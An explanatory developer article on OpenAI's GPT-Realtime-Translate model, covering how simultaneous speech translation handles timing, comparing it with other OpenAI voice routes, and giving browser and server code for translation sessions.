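# GPT-Realtime-Translate: OpenAI's live speech translation model for developers

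## What the model does and how live speech translation works

GPT-Realtime-Translate is an OpenAI model that translates live speech. While a person is still talking, it produces speech in another language and a written transcript. This is simultaneous translation, which human interpreters do at the United Nations. Most machine translation is easier because the software has the whole text before it starts.

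OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-Translate on 7 May 2026 in its Realtime API, which lets a developer's program stream audio to and from OpenAI's models over an open connection. The model translates speech from more than 70 languages into 13, and OpenAI suggested it for customer support, cross-border sales, teaching, events and media. Two other audio models came out the same day. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) described GPT-Realtime-2 as a voice model that reasons through spoken requests, uses software tools and carries a conversation forward. GPT-Realtime-Whisper transcribes speech as the speaker talks. That day, Reuters' *OpenAI unveils three audio models for real-time voice tasks* (2026) presented the launch as a move beyond transcription and chat, towards software agents that act during a live conversation.

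GPT-Realtime-2 also listens and talks back, so a newcomer can easily confuse it with the translation model. Suppose a caller asks in German when the shop opens. GPT-Realtime-2 would try to answer. GPT-Realtime-Translate, set to English, should put out the same question in English and leave the answering to whoever is on the line. OpenAI's developer guide, OpenAI's *Realtime translation*, draws the line in the same place: in a voice-agent session the model acts as an assistant, and in a translation session it acts as an interpreter. (For assistants the guide now recommends gpt-realtime-2.1, a later version.)

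In a voice agent session, the user and the model also take turns, whereas a translation session runs continuously. While the developer's program keeps sending audio, including the silence between phrases, it receives translated audio and text in small pieces called deltas.

### Speaking now or waiting for more

A live translator has only what the speaker has said so far, whereas someone translating a finished document can read the whole sentence first. The live translator therefore has to choose repeatedly between translating more now and waiting for more speech. According to *Babelfish* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), early output keeps the delay short but risks errors that the system cannot take back, while waiting gives a better translation later.

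How serious this problem is depends on the two languages. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for English and Japanese, shortened here to "I met the man who was wearing a red hat". The English sentence starts with the subject and main verb, but Japanese puts the main verb last and a description before the noun it describes. One natural translation is *watashi wa akai bōshi o kabutte ita otoko ni atta*, which is word by word "I, red hat, was wearing, man, met".

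A system translating "I met the man who was wearing a red hat" into Japanese can safely produce *watashi wa* ("I") after the first word. It can't safely translate the next words yet, because "met" belongs at the very end of the Japanese sentence and any description of the man must come before "the man". A cautious system keeps both in memory, stays silent through "who was wearing a red hat", and then produces the rest of the Japanese at once.

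A system translating from English to Japanese can sometimes recover from starting too early. Suppose it translates "I met the man" as *watashi wa otoko ni atta*, a complete and correct sentence, before the speaker mentions the man's red hat. It can no longer fit the hat into that sentence, but it can add a second one, "he was wearing a red hat". This keeps the facts but makes the translation clumsier and longer, and leaves the system further behind the speaker.

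When translating from Japanese to English, a system may have to wait for the end of the sentence or guess. In a Japanese sentence about meeting someone, only the last word shows whether the meeting happened, with *atta* for "met" and *awanakatta* for "did not meet". In English, that information comes right after "I". If the system guesses "I met" and is wrong, the listener hears the opposite of what the speaker said. A system can rewrite subtitles on the screen, but it can't change speech the listener has already heard.

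### Cascades and waiting rules

The traditional design, called a cascade, runs separate systems in sequence. A speech recogniser turns the audio into text, a translation model turns that text into the target language, and a speech synthesiser reads the result aloud. This lets a developer replace one system without changing the others, and read the text passed between them to find where an error came from.

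It also loses information and passes on errors between stages. If the recogniser mishears a word, the translation model translates the wrong word. The transcript doesn't preserve tone and pace, so the developer has to approximate them with markup or instructions for the synthetic voice. The translation model is often an offline model, which needs a complete sentence as input. The stream of speech therefore has to be cut into pieces, which is difficult because people do not reliably pause where their sentences end. Much of the research avoids this problem by using speech that somebody has already cut up. Deng and colleagues cite a survey of 110 papers on simultaneous speech translation in which more than 80% did so.

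Cascades still dominated the 2026 round of IWSLT, an evaluation campaign for spoken-language translation. Koshkin and colleagues count only one entry that went from speech to translation in a single model. A cascade does not by itself determine when to translate, so researchers have added a separate rule for timing.

The simplest rule is to wait for a fixed number of words. Under wait-k, which Mingbo Ma and colleagues proposed in 2018, the system takes in *k* source words, puts out one word of translation, and then alternates between taking in one word and putting out one. Output word *i* therefore comes after source word *i* + *k* − 1, or after the end of the sentence if that comes sooner. The red hat sentence has ten English words and six units of output, counting each Japanese phrase as one word. The table shows the schedule for a short wait and a long one.

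| Japanese output | Meaning | English word it depends on | Last word heard if *k* = 3 | Last word heard if *k* = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *watashi wa* | I | I (1st) | the (3rd) | a (8th) |
| *akai* | red | red (9th) | man (4th) | red (9th) |
| *bōshi o* | hat | hat (10th) | who (5th) | hat (10th) |
| *kabutte ita* | was wearing | hat (10th) | was (6th) | hat (10th) |
| *otoko ni* | man | man (4th) | wearing (7th) | hat (10th) |
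| *atta* | met | met (2nd) | a (8th) | hat (10th) |

With *k* = 3, the system must output "red" when the speaker has only reached "man", and it finishes the Japanese sentence before the speaker mentions a hat. It must either invent the description or leave it out. It even has to guess the verb for "was wearing", because Japanese uses different verbs for hats, shirts and shoes.

The smallest *k* that avoids guessing here is 8. At 150 words a minute, the first word of Japanese comes after a little over three seconds. That delay may be bearable, but *k* is fixed, so it also applies to sentences the system could have translated almost word for word. Koshkin and colleagues make the same argument with German, where the verb of a subordinate clause comes last, so a small *k* forces the system to guess the verb and a large *k* delays the whole translation.

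Later methods let the wait vary with the sentence. One of them retranslates all the speech received so far each time more arrives, and outputs only the opening words on which successive attempts agree. Suppose the attempt after "I met the man" gives *watashi wa otoko ni atta*, and the attempt at the full sentence begins *watashi wa akai bōshi o*. They agree only on *watashi wa*, so the system correctly outputs just those words. But if the attempts after "I met the man" and "I met the man who" happen to be the same, the system commits to the short sentence and can no longer fit in the hat. Other researchers train a separate controller to decide when to wait. Koshkin and colleagues object that such a controller has no connection to the translation model, which is where information about what is still missing would be.

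### Speech models that take turns

Models that take in audio and respond in audio don't need an intermediate transcript. OpenAI's Realtime API included such models before 2026, and developers could prompt them to translate, but the models waited for the speaker to stop before responding.

An OpenAI recipe for developers, *One way translation* (erikakettleson-openai, 2025), shows how this worked. It was added to the company's public code collection in March 2025, and OpenAI's *Audio & Voice* catalogue still lists it as *Multi-Language One-Way Translation with the Realtime API*. The recipe's example is a conference room where a speaker talks in English and a participant with headphones listens in Tagalog. The speaker's browser captured the audio and sent a copy to a separate session for each target language, each with its own written prompt. GPT-4o Realtime, the speech model of the time, translated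 from the raw audio, and a server sent the results to the listeners, who picked a language from a menu.

The model worked from raw sound, so it had access to the speaker's emotion and pace, and erikakettleson-openai thought this brought machine translation closer to a live interpreter than ever before. But the API treated each translation as a reply, which began only after the user had finished speaking. The speaker had to pause to let the translation catch up. The application could record more speech while a translation played, but only up to a limited length. The recipe describes its turn-based models as suited to conversation, while a one-way broadcast needed "uninterrupted, UN-style live translation".

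With this recipe, a faster model would shorten only part of the delay. If someone talks for twenty seconds before pausing, and the model replies at the end of the turn, the audience hears no translation for those twenty seconds, however fast the model runs. Removing that wait requires a session that doesn't depend on turns, which OpenAI added with GPT-Realtime-Translate.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the model

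OpenAI's model page for *gpt-realtime-translate* describes a streaming speech-to-speech model that accepts audio and returns audio and text while the source audio is still arriving. It does not accept written text or images. Its context window, the amount of material it can take into account at once, is 16,000 tokens, and its output limit is 2,000 tokens. Tokens are the small units in which such models handle text or sound. The model's knowledge cutoff is 30 September 2024.

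The model's knowledge cutoff is more than nineteen months before its release, so it may not recognize the name of a company, medicine or politician that became known in 2025. OpenAI does not give the number of tokens in a minute of speech, so developers cannot work out from the page's context figure how much of a long lecture the model can still use when translating the current sentence.

Microsoft, which also hosts the model, contrasts it in *GPT Realtime Translate* with pipelines that split audio into segments before translating, and claims that it works "without segmenting or buffering". This description is useful for developers, who don't have to cut the audio into sentences first. But it can't mean that the model never waits, because any system that translates into Japanese without guessing must sometimes do so, as the red hat example shows.

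OpenAI has not published the model's size, and Koshkin and colleagues, who tested it, list the number of parameters as unknown. Neither the announcement nor the model page describes the training data. It is also unclear whether the service uses a single neural network. The term "speech-to-speech" describes only the input and output, so it would also fit a cascade of separate models. OpenAI's guide mentions a "different architecture" for translation sessions, but the comparison that follows covers connections and messages, not network design.

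Above all, OpenAI has not explained how the model settles when to speak.

### How a model can learn when to wait

Two open research models from 2026 show possible ways to translate speech live, though OpenAI has not said that GPT-Realtime-Translate works like either of them. Both output only text, so they illustrate how a translation can be timed but not how the voice is produced.

Koshkin and colleagues at the Tokyo company SB Intuitions built Hikari, a model whose vocabulary includes a token that means "wait", so it needs no separate rule for when to wait. For every 80 milliseconds of audio, the model produces either a piece of the translation or the wait token, so a single prediction determines both what it says and when. The probability of waiting rises when the next word is uncertain.

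The difficulty lies in finding examples to learn from. Recordings of professional interpreters alongside the original speech would be ideal, but Koshkin and colleagues found them rare and mostly limited to official and diplomatic talk, so they manufactured their own. They started from 62,300 hours of audio, mainly podcasts, and produced a transcript with the start and end time of every word. A language model translated the transcript sentence by sentence. Another program then matched each translated word to the source word it came from. For a translated word *y* whose source word ends at time *e*, the release time *t* has to satisfy

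*t*(*y*) ≥ *e* + *δ*,

where *δ* is a random delay of up to 200 milliseconds. Wait tokens fill the gaps. In the red hat sentence, *akai* cannot appear until the speaker has finished saying "red". The words for "man" and "met" were available long before, but they stand later in the Japanese, so they queue behind the hat. Trained on millions of such moments, Hikari does what the cautious interpreter does. In one recorded run it paused for nearly two seconds during a long English description and then released the Japanese in a burst once it had heard "hat".

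A model trained to wait may wait too much. With one token for every 20 milliseconds of audio, about 90% of the training tokens would have been wait tokens, and the model learned to wait too often. The longer step of 80 milliseconds helped. Koshkin and colleagues then trained the model further on examples in which they had deliberately delayed the translation. They excluded the artificial waiting from what the model learned, so that it learned to catch up without also learning to fall behind. This cut the average delay by between 0.3 and 1.5 seconds, depending on the language, and raised BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, by between 6.65 and 11.11 points. A system with badly learned timing can evidently be both slow and inaccurate, and it has to trade speed against quality only after its timing has been fixed.

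Babelfish, a model for English and Chinese by Deng and colleagues at the company Timekettle and Xinjiang University, learns its timing from another speech model's word probabilities. It processes speech in 320-millisecond pieces. After each piece, it either adds to its translation or waits, and it never revises earlier output. To prepare the training examples, Deng and colleagues gave a finished translation to a speech model that normally processes the full recording. They then gave the model longer and longer openings of the speech and recorded the probability it assigned to each word of the translation at each step.

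Scores rise in steep jumps. In the worked example, the score of one piece of a Chinese word goes from −7.969 after 1.6 seconds of audio to −0.537 after 1.92 seconds. These scores are logarithms of probabilities, so the piece's probability rose from about 0.03% to about 58%, because the speaker had said what the model needed in that third of a second. A word counts as ready when its score comes within 1.0 of the score it gets with the whole recording, meaning its probability is at least 37% of its final value. Words are released in order, and each release is moved to the end of the current 320-millisecond segment of audio.

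The two methods differ in how they treat guessing. In Hikari's training data, a translated word never comes before the source word that the program matched to it, so the examples contain no guessing of that kind. Babelfish's method requires only that the word has become probable, and Deng and colleagues note that some words can be predicted from the translation so far, before the relevant speech arrives. Human interpreters also guess ahead, often by making assumptions about what a speaker is going to say. Guessing saves time but will sometimes produce errors.

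Outsiders can judge only from GPT-Realtime-Translate's behaviour whether it anticipates in this way. When Koshkin and colleagues ran it on five sets of English recordings, it lagged further behind the speaker into Japanese than into German on all five, as one would expect from a system that waits for later words instead of anticipating them. They also found that the network and OpenAI's servers accounted for at most about one second of the several-second lag, so most of the delay seems to come from the model's own timing, which a faster connection would not change.

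## Deciding whether the model fits the job

A developer should check language support first, because no setting can make up for a missing language. OpenAI's announcement, model page and developer guide don't list the 70-plus input languages or the 13 output languages. Other companies have published lists, but they differ. Wiro, which resells access to AI models, includes Vietnamese among the 13 output languages but not Arabic. BibiGPT, which makes subtitling software, includes Arabic. At least one of these lists is wrong, and neither company is an authoritative source.

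A few output languages appear to be supported. OpenAI's guide uses Spanish and French as example outputs, and Koshkin and colleagues had the model translate into German and Japanese. English is almost certainly supported too. For any other language, a developer can request it in a test session and ask a native speaker to listen to the result. OpenAI's *Changelog* has no entry for the model between its release and 5 November, so there is no sign that languages were added in that period.

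### Who can talk to whom

In a two-way conversation, each person's language has to work both as input and as output. Both languages must therefore be among the 13, which allows 13 × 12 ÷ 2 = 78 pairs. (This assumes that the model also accepts all 13 as input, which seems safe.)

If there are exactly 70 input languages, 57 of them are input only. Pairing these with the 13 output languages gives 741 pairs that work in one direction. The 1,596 pairs in which both languages are input only don't work at all. That leaves 78 pairs, about 3% of the 2,415 total, that allow full conversation. The model can probably handle a much higher share of real conversations, since OpenAI had good reason to choose widely spoken languages for output.

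The model suits a call in which a German customer tells a Japanese manufacturer's engineer about a faulty pump. One session translates the customer's German into Japanese, and a second translates the engineer's Japanese into German. Word order will probably cause long waits in both directions, but each person hears the other in their own language.

Suppose a patient who speaks only Tamil phones a clinic where the staff speak English. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s New Model Translates 70+ Languages in Realtime Speech*, the voice-software company BolnaAI tested the model on Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, so the model evidently accepts Tamil speech. OpenAI has not named Tamil as an output language. If it isn't one, the receptionist would hear the patient's question in English, but the clinic would need another system to translate the replies into Tamil.

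The same limit wouldn't matter if the Tamil speaker were lecturing to an English-speaking audience, because nobody would need English translated into Tamil unless the audience asked questions.

### OpenAI's other ways to translate speech

Developers can also translate speech with other OpenAI products, by telling a voice agent to translate, by transcribing the speech and then translating the text, or by using GPT-Live-1, a newer model that listens and speaks at the same time.

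| Route | Delay | Control over the translation | Output languages | Software tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Realtime-Translate | Starts while the speaker is talking, and runs several seconds behind | Little beyond the target language | 13 | None |
| Voice agent (gpt-realtime-2.1) | Starts when the speaker stops | Written instructions | No fixed list; a 2025 OpenAI sample used Tagalog | Yes |
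| Live transcription, then text translation | Depends on the application's own timing rule | Separate control of each stage | Those of the text model; speech also needs a suitable voice | Yes, through the text model |
| GPT-Live-1 | Can speak while listening, but untimed as a translator | Written instructions and keyword hints | No list for translation | Yes, through a second model |

Developers can also tell a voice agent built on GPT-Realtime-2.1 to translate. OpenAI released that model on 6 July 2026, and it recognizes letters and digits better and handles noise, silence and interruptions better. Its main advantage for translation is that developers can write instructions for it, such as to leave product names in English or use the formal *Sie* in German. It can also look up an order during the call, which an interpreter can't.

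A voice agent waits for the end of each turn before translating, as in the conference recipe, so if the clinic used one to translate from English into Tamil, the receptionist would have to keep to short sentences. The clinic could still use GPT-Realtime-Translate for the patient's half of the call, so only one direction would be slow.

A voice agent may also reply to a speaker instead of translating. Instructions can forbid it to answer questions, but OpenAI still built the model for conversation. A developer should test it with sentences that invite a reply, such as "Can you help me?" or "Stop translating for a moment." OpenAI also lets developers switch on short opening phrases such as "let me check that", which a listener could mistake for the other person's words. More reasoning can add delay, and *Realtime and audio*, OpenAI's overview of its voice products, advises starting with the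 low reasoning setting for most voice agents.

Working samples of this approach exist, but they are demonstrations and not tests of quality. They include the one-way conference recipe from 2025 and Twilio's *Live Translation with OpenAI's Realtime API*, an application that translates what a customer and a contact-centre agent say on a call and speaks the translation to the other party. Twilio considers the delay short enough for natural conversation. That is plausible for a support call, where people mostly take turns, but much less so for a lecture.

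Older code is worth checking before reuse because it may rely on a model or interface that OpenAI has retired or plans to retire. OpenAI removed the test version of the Realtime API on 12 May 2026, and the conference recipe predates the finished version. The recipe also uses GPT-4o Realtime, which OpenAI will shut down on 20 January 2027. OpenAI recommends gpt-realtime-2.1 as the replacement.

**Transcription followed by text translation** has the strengths and weaknesses of any cascade. OpenAI improved the first stage in July 2026 with GPT-Live-Transcribe, a live transcription model. OpenAI says developers can give it keywords, a list of expected languages and a written description of the context. A hospital could enter the names of its doctors and medicines before a call. OpenAI's guide lists no comparable option for GPT-Realtime-Translate.

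OpenAI released a second model, GPT-Transcribe, for finished recordings, and its scores give some idea of what to expect. IT之家's *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026) reports an error rate of 19.27% across 22 languages of Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, compared with 40.37% for OpenAI's older whisper-1. On real-world recordings in nine languages, the rates were 8.98% for GPT-Transcribe and 15.21% for whisper-1. Written context raised GPT-Transcribe's accuracy modestly on a test of context-dependent speech, from 41.6% to 45.2%. A live model may do worse because it has to output words before it receives the audio that follows.

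The developer's application also has to determine when the text model has enough of a sentence to translate, which GPT-Realtime-Translate does internally. GPT-Realtime-Whisper, the live transcription model from May, lets the developer choose a shorter delay for earlier text or a longer one for a better transcript, but that setting doesn't determine when to translate.

This route makes most sense for captions, which the application can correct. It is less attractive for speech because OpenAI will shut down its dedicated text-to-speech models on 6 January 2027 and recommends replacing them with gpt-realtime-2.1-mini, a small voice-agent model. A new spoken cascade built only from OpenAI's recommended models would therefore use a conversational model to read the translation aloud.

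**GPT-Live-1.** OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) presented the GPT-Live models in July as the new basis for ChatGPT's voice mode. GPT-Live-1 became available in the API on 10 September. It costs $0.05 a minute, compared with $0.034 for GPT-Realtime-Translate. On paper, it combines the advantages of the other routes. It doesn't have to wait for its turn, it follows written instructions on tone and pace, it passes difficult reasoning and tool use to a text model the developer chooses, and it works over the telephone.

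There is no evidence that GPT-Live-1 can interpret between languages. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench, which tests how a model handles pauses, interruptions and changes of speaker, but it gives no translation scores. The language-teaching company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems, because it gave them more time to think.

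Holding back while someone else is talking suits a tutor, but it may be a problem in a simultaneous interpreter, who has to talk at the same time as the speaker. Written instructions might overcome this tendency. If they don't, GPT-Live-1 would be a more expensive translator that still waits for the speaker to finish, as others do.

In *ChatGPT Voice Live als Übersetzer im Test* (2026), the hosts of the German programme *t3n MeisterPrompter* tried the July version in ChatGPT. According to the headline, the test explains why the new assistant "nervt" (gets on people's nerves). That verdict is discouraging, but it is hardly a measure of translation quality, and it concerns the consumer app before developers could give the model their own instructions through the API.

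OpenAI is investing in GPT-Live. In October it added nine voices for German, French, Hindi, Japanese and Korean, and a tool for creating a voice from a written description. Better voices might eventually lead developers to use GPT-Live for translation. For now it is something to experiment with, and GPT-Realtime-Translate is the safer choice for translating long, uninterrupted speech into a language it supports.

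### What the model cannot do

GPT-Realtime-Translate accepts only audio. According to OpenAI, it supports neither function calling, which lets a model use software tools, nor fine-tuning, which trains a model further on a customer's own examples.

The lack of function calling is easy to work around, because the model produces a transcript as it translates. If a caller reads out an order number, the application can send the transcript to a second model, which finds the order and displays it to the agent while the interpreting continues. Microsoft suggests the translation model for international voice assistants, which would need a similar arrangement. GPT-Realtime-Translate could translate what the user says, but another model would have to work out the answer.

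Specialist vocabulary is harder to handle because a developer can't give GPT-Realtime-Translate a document, such as an agenda or a list of names, or train it on past meetings. If it keeps getting a medicine's name wrong, the application can correct the captions but not the spoken translation. A business that depends on such names has a good reason to prefer an alternative that accepts written instructions or keyword hints.

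OpenAI is unlikely to add fine-tuning later. On the day it released the model, the company told customers that organisations new to fine-tuning could no longer use its self-service platform. Existing customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027.

OpenAI also offers no dated version of the model. For many models, a developer can choose a fixed version, or snapshot, whose behaviour stays the same when OpenAI releases an update. This model has only a general name, *gpt-realtime-translate*, so OpenAI could change the model behind it, and an application's translations might differ from one day to the next. Developers who keep the recordings from their first round of tests can use them to check for changes.

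Microsoft and OpenAI also publish different limits for what appears to be the same model, and neither explains the difference. Microsoft's catalogue lists a context window of 128,000 tokens and an output limit of 4,096, while OpenAI lists 16,000 and 2,000. Microsoft may run the model with different settings, or somebody may have copied a figure from the wrong model, since GPT-Realtime-2 also has a context window of 128,000 tokens. Until one of the companies clears this up, developers should plan around OpenAI's lower figures and test with a recording as long as their longest event.

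### Availability and current status

Developers can use the model directly from OpenAI or through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. OpenAI says applications based in the EU can use its Realtime API with EU data residency, its arrangement for keeping data in Europe.

In October 2026, Microsoft listed the model as generally available in three regions (Canada Central, France Central and India South) and promised more. A company in Japan or Brazil would have to set it up in a distant region, which may add to the delay. Microsoft offers it as a pay-as-you-go "Global Standard" deployment. Customers with strict rules on where they can process audio may want to check what "Global" means for where their audio is processed, even if they choose the French region.

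As of late November 2026, OpenAI had neither replaced the model nor scheduled its retirement. It is not on OpenAI's 18 November list of planned shutdowns, and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, an independent tracker, still showed it as active on 26 November. The model also seems unchanged since its release in May, as there is no public record of an update. Over the same period, OpenAI revised its main voice-agent model and released GPT-Live-1, GPT-Live-1.1 and two transcription models.

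On 26 August, OpenAI announced that it would close an older translation service, which turns recorded speech into English text, on 26 February 2027. It recommends that customers switch to the live translation service that GPT-Realtime-Translate runs on, which suggests that it expects to keep live translation going beyond February. The replacement is awkward for people with finished recordings, who would have to stream each file as if somebody were speaking.

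OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but only three for specialised variants, and it makes exceptions for safety and legal reasons. Its examples of specialised variants are chat, coding and research models, so it isn't clear which period would apply to a translation model. A cautious developer would plan for three months. OpenAI emails customers who use a model it is about to retire, and an application can also check OpenAI's list of models, which includes a shutdown date once there is one.

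## Connecting an application

An application uses GPT-Realtime-Translate by opening a translation session, sending it audio and playing the returned translation. A browser does this over WebRTC, a standard for live audio and video that handles capture, transport and playback. A server uses a WebSocket, a two-way connection that carries raw audio and messages. OpenAI recommends WebRTC when the browser records or plays the sound, and a WebSocket when the sound already reaches a server, as in a phone system or a broadcast.

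### The life of a translation session

In a voice-agent session, the server has to detect when each user turn ends. By default, according to *Realtime*, OpenAI's reference for these sessions, half a second of silence ends a turn, and the server cancels the rest of a response if the user starts speaking during it. The application can also request a response by sending a `response.create` message.

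These defaults cause trouble for anyone who uses a voice agent as an interpreter. If a lecturer says "I met the man", hesitates for a second and carries on, the agent starts translating the fragment and then breaks off because the lecturer is talking again. Developers can change both settings, but the agent still takes turns with the speaker.

A translation session has neither turns nor `response.create`, because the incoming audio itself sets off the translation.

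The addresses and message names differ too:

| | Voice-agent session | Translation session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebSocket connection | `/v1/realtime` | `/v1/realtime/translations` |
| Client secret for a browser | `/v1/realtime/client_secrets` | `/v1/realtime/translations/client_secrets` |
| WebRTC connection | `/v1/realtime/calls` | `/v1/realtime/translations/calls` |
| What starts the output | The end of a turn, or `response.create` | Incoming audio |
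| Message with output audio | `response.output_audio.delta` | `session.output_audio.delta` |
| Ending the session | Close the connection | Send `session.close` and wait for `session.closed` |

Code for a voice agent therefore won't work as a translator if the developer changes only the model's name. Microsoft, however, says developers connect to its hosted copy the same way they connect to its other realtime models. Developers on Microsoft Foundry should check which address and message names their deployment uses before they copy OpenAI's code.

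### Connecting from a browser

The browser needs permission to open a session, but it can't hold the developer's main API key, because anyone can read the code and data of a web page. The developer's server keeps the key and uses it to request a client secret, a short-lived token that the browser can use instead. The server sends a request like this one to the client-secret address:

```json
{
  "expires_after": { "anchor": "created_at", "seconds": 60 },
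  "session": {
    "model": "gpt-realtime-translate",
    "audio": {
      "input": { "noise_reduction": { "type": "near_field" } },
      "output": { "language": "en" }
    }
  }
}
```

The first part makes the secret expire after 60 seconds. The second sets the model and English as the target language, and turns on sound cleanup for a close microphone. OpenAI returns the secret, a string that starts with `ek_`, with its expiry time and the session's settings.

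According to OpenAI's *Translations*, the reference for this request, a secret can last from 10 to 7,200 seconds, with a default of 600. One secret can open several sessions. After it expires, it can't open new ones, but sessions that have already started can continue. Somebody who steals a ten-minute secret could therefore start several sessions at the developer's expense and keep them running after the ten minutes are up.

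A short lifetime reduces that risk, but it means the page should request the secret when the user presses "Start". If the page requests it while loading, the secret will have expired for a user who waits eleven minutes before pressing the button. The developer's server should also check who is requesting a secret. OpenAI's example omits a login check to keep the code short, so any visitor to a public site running that code could obtain secrets.

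Once it has the secret, the browser asks for the microphone and prepares the connection:

```javascript
const mic = await navigator.mediaDevices.getUserMedia({ audio: true });
const call = new RTCPeerConnection();
call.addTrack(mic.getAudioTracks()[0], mic);

call.ontrack = (e) => { player.srcObject = e.streams[0]; };

const channel = call.createDataChannel("oai-events");
channel.onmessage = (m) => {
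  const event = JSON.parse(m.data);
  if (event.type === "session.output_transcript.delta") {
    captions.append(event.delta);
  }
};
```

The first three lines capture the user's voice and attach it to a new WebRTC connection. When OpenAI's audio track arrives, the `ontrack` line plays the translated speech through `player`, an audio element on the page. The remaining lines open a data channel, which carries text messages alongside the audio, and add each piece of the translated transcript to the captions.

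Nothing has reached OpenAI yet. The browser has to send an offer, which is a text description of the audio formats and network routes it can use, and receive an answer. In the next example, `API` stands for the base address of OpenAI's API and `secret` for the client secret.

```javascript
await call.setLocalDescription(await call.createOffer());

const reply = await fetch(API + "/v1/realtime/translations/calls", {
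  method: "POST",
  headers: {
    "Content-Type": "application/sdp",
    Authorization: "Bearer " + secret
  },
  body: call.localDescription.sdp
});
if (!reply.ok) throw new Error(await reply.text());

await call.setRemoteDescription({ type: "answer", sdp: await reply.text() });
```

After the last line, the two sides connect and the translation can begin. The order matters because the offer describes only the tracks and channels that exist when the browser creates it. A developer who adds the data channel afterwards may hear the translation but receive no captions.

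WebRTC compresses the audio, converts it to the right format and plays the result, so the developer doesn't have to process any sound. It also makes muting simple, because when the page disables the microphone track, the browser sends the silence that a translation session needs.

For a webinar or a video playing in another browser tab, the page can call `getDisplayMedia()` instead of `getUserMedia()`. The user then picks a tab to share, and the page sends that tab's audio to the session in the same way.

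### Connecting from a server

A server can use the main API key directly, so it doesn't need a client secret. This Python code opens the connection and sets the target language, with `WS_API` standing for the WebSocket form of the base address:

```python
ws = websocket.create_connection(
    WS_API + "/v1/realtime/translations?model=gpt-realtime-translate",
    header=["Authorization: Bearer " + os.environ["OPENAI_API_KEY"]],
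)
ws.send(json.dumps({
    "type": "session.update",
    "session": {"audio": {"output": {"language": "en"}}},
}))
```

Developers specify the model in the connection address and set the language with `session.update`. They can't change the model once the session exists. OpenAI doesn't rule out changing the language later with another `session.update`, but it doesn't explain what would happen to a sentence in progress. Developers who want to offer a language menu should either test a change in the middle of a sentence or open a new session for each choice.

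The server then has to supply audio in exactly one format: 24 kHz PCM16, mono, with the lower byte of each sample first. PCM16 is uncompressed sound that stores each sample as a 16-bit number. JSON messages can't contain raw bytes, so the server converts the audio to base64, which represents every three bytes as four text characters. The data rate follows from these figures:

24,000 samples a second × 2 bytes = 48,000 bytes a second

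48,000 × 4 ÷ 3 = 64,000 bytes a second after encoding

The outgoing audio alone uses 512 kilobits a second, or about 230 megabytes an hour. Translated speech in the same format uses the same bandwidth again while it plays. A data centre can handle this easily, but it's a lot for a phone on a weak mobile connection, where WebRTC's compressed audio is a better choice.

The service processes audio in 200-millisecond frames and works best if the application sends chunks of that length, according to *RealtimeTranslationInputAudioBufferAppendEvent*, a page of documentation for OpenAI's Ruby library. Each chunk then holds 9,600 bytes, or 12,800 characters of base64. The server stores shorter chunks until it has a full frame and splits longer ones into several frames. One-second chunks would work, but the start of each would wait up to a second before leaving the application, adding avoidable delay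 to a system that already runs several seconds behind.

The application must keep sending audio while nobody is speaking. If it stops and later resumes, the model treats the new audio as a direct continuation of the old. For example, a customer might say "We won't sign", wait three seconds, and go on, "Today I'm calling about the warranty." If the application removes the silence, it sends something closer to "We won't sign today. I'm calling about the warranty." Many audio programs remove silence automatically, so developers should check for this early.

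Sending silence after the last word probably also helps the model finish translating. OpenAI's description suggests that the model's clock advances only with incoming audio, so if the application stops sending audio too soon, the model may keep waiting for more speech and leave the end of the sentence untranslated.

The following loop sends real audio when there is some and silence when there isn't:

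```python
SILENCE = bytes(9600)        # 200 ms of zeros

while source_is_open():
    chunk = next_chunk(timeout=0.2) or SILENCE
    ws.send(json.dumps({
        "type": "session.input_audio_buffer.append",
        "audio": base64.b64encode(chunk).decode("ascii"),
    }))
```

Here `next_chunk` is the developer's own function. It waits up to 200 milliseconds for a full chunk from the microphone or phone system and returns nothing if none arrives. A production version also has to handle late chunks. If it sends silence in place of a late chunk and then sends the chunk as well, the stream becomes 200 milliseconds longer than the real conversation, and on a poor connection the extra time adds up.

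### Receiving the translation

The application has to receive while it sends, so the server normally runs a second loop alongside the first:

```python
while True:
    event = json.loads(ws.recv())
    match event["type"]:
        case "session.output_audio.delta":
            speaker_queue.put(base64.b64decode(event["delta"]))
        case "session.output_transcript.delta":
            translated_text += event["delta"]
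        case "session.input_transcript.delta":
            source_text += event["delta"]
        case "error":
            report(event)
            break
        case "session.closed":
            break
```

The first case handles translated speech. According to OpenAI's *RealtimeTranslationOutputAudioDeltaEvent*, each delta contains 200 milliseconds of PCM16 audio and has optional fields for the sample rate and number of channels. The code queues the deltas because they may arrive faster than a loudspeaker can play them, and two played at once would be unintelligible.

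The second case builds the translated transcript. The application should join the deltas exactly as they arrive, because a delta can end in the middle of a word. If "The pu" arrives before "mp is leaking", a program that adds a space between deltas will display "The pu mp is leaking".

*RealtimeTranslationOutputTranscriptDeltaEvent*, from the documentation of OpenAI's Java library, describes the transcript deltas as "append-only", so the model can't revise a caption after sending it, just as it can't revise speech it has already sent. Any correction has to come from the application.

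Both kinds of output can include `elapsed_ms`, a time value that advances in 200-millisecond steps. An application can use it to line up captions with the voice. Several deltas can share one value, so a program that uses it as a unique key for storing captions would overwrite some of them.

The third case, the source transcript, works only if the developer has turned it on. OpenAI's guide includes code to receive it, but the settings in the same example don't turn it on. If a developer copies that example and sees no source text, the cause is probably the missing setting rather than the receiving code.

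### Closing without losing the last sentence

The translation runs several seconds behind the speaker, so if the application closes the connection as soon as the speaker finishes, the listener may miss the last sentence.

To avoid this, the application stops sending audio and sends one more message:

```json
{ "type": "session.close" }
```

The service then processes the audio it still holds, sends the remaining speech and text, and finishes with `session.closed`. The receiving loop has to keep running until that message arrives, and the application should close the WebSocket only after that. The application should also let its queued audio finish playing before it ends the call.

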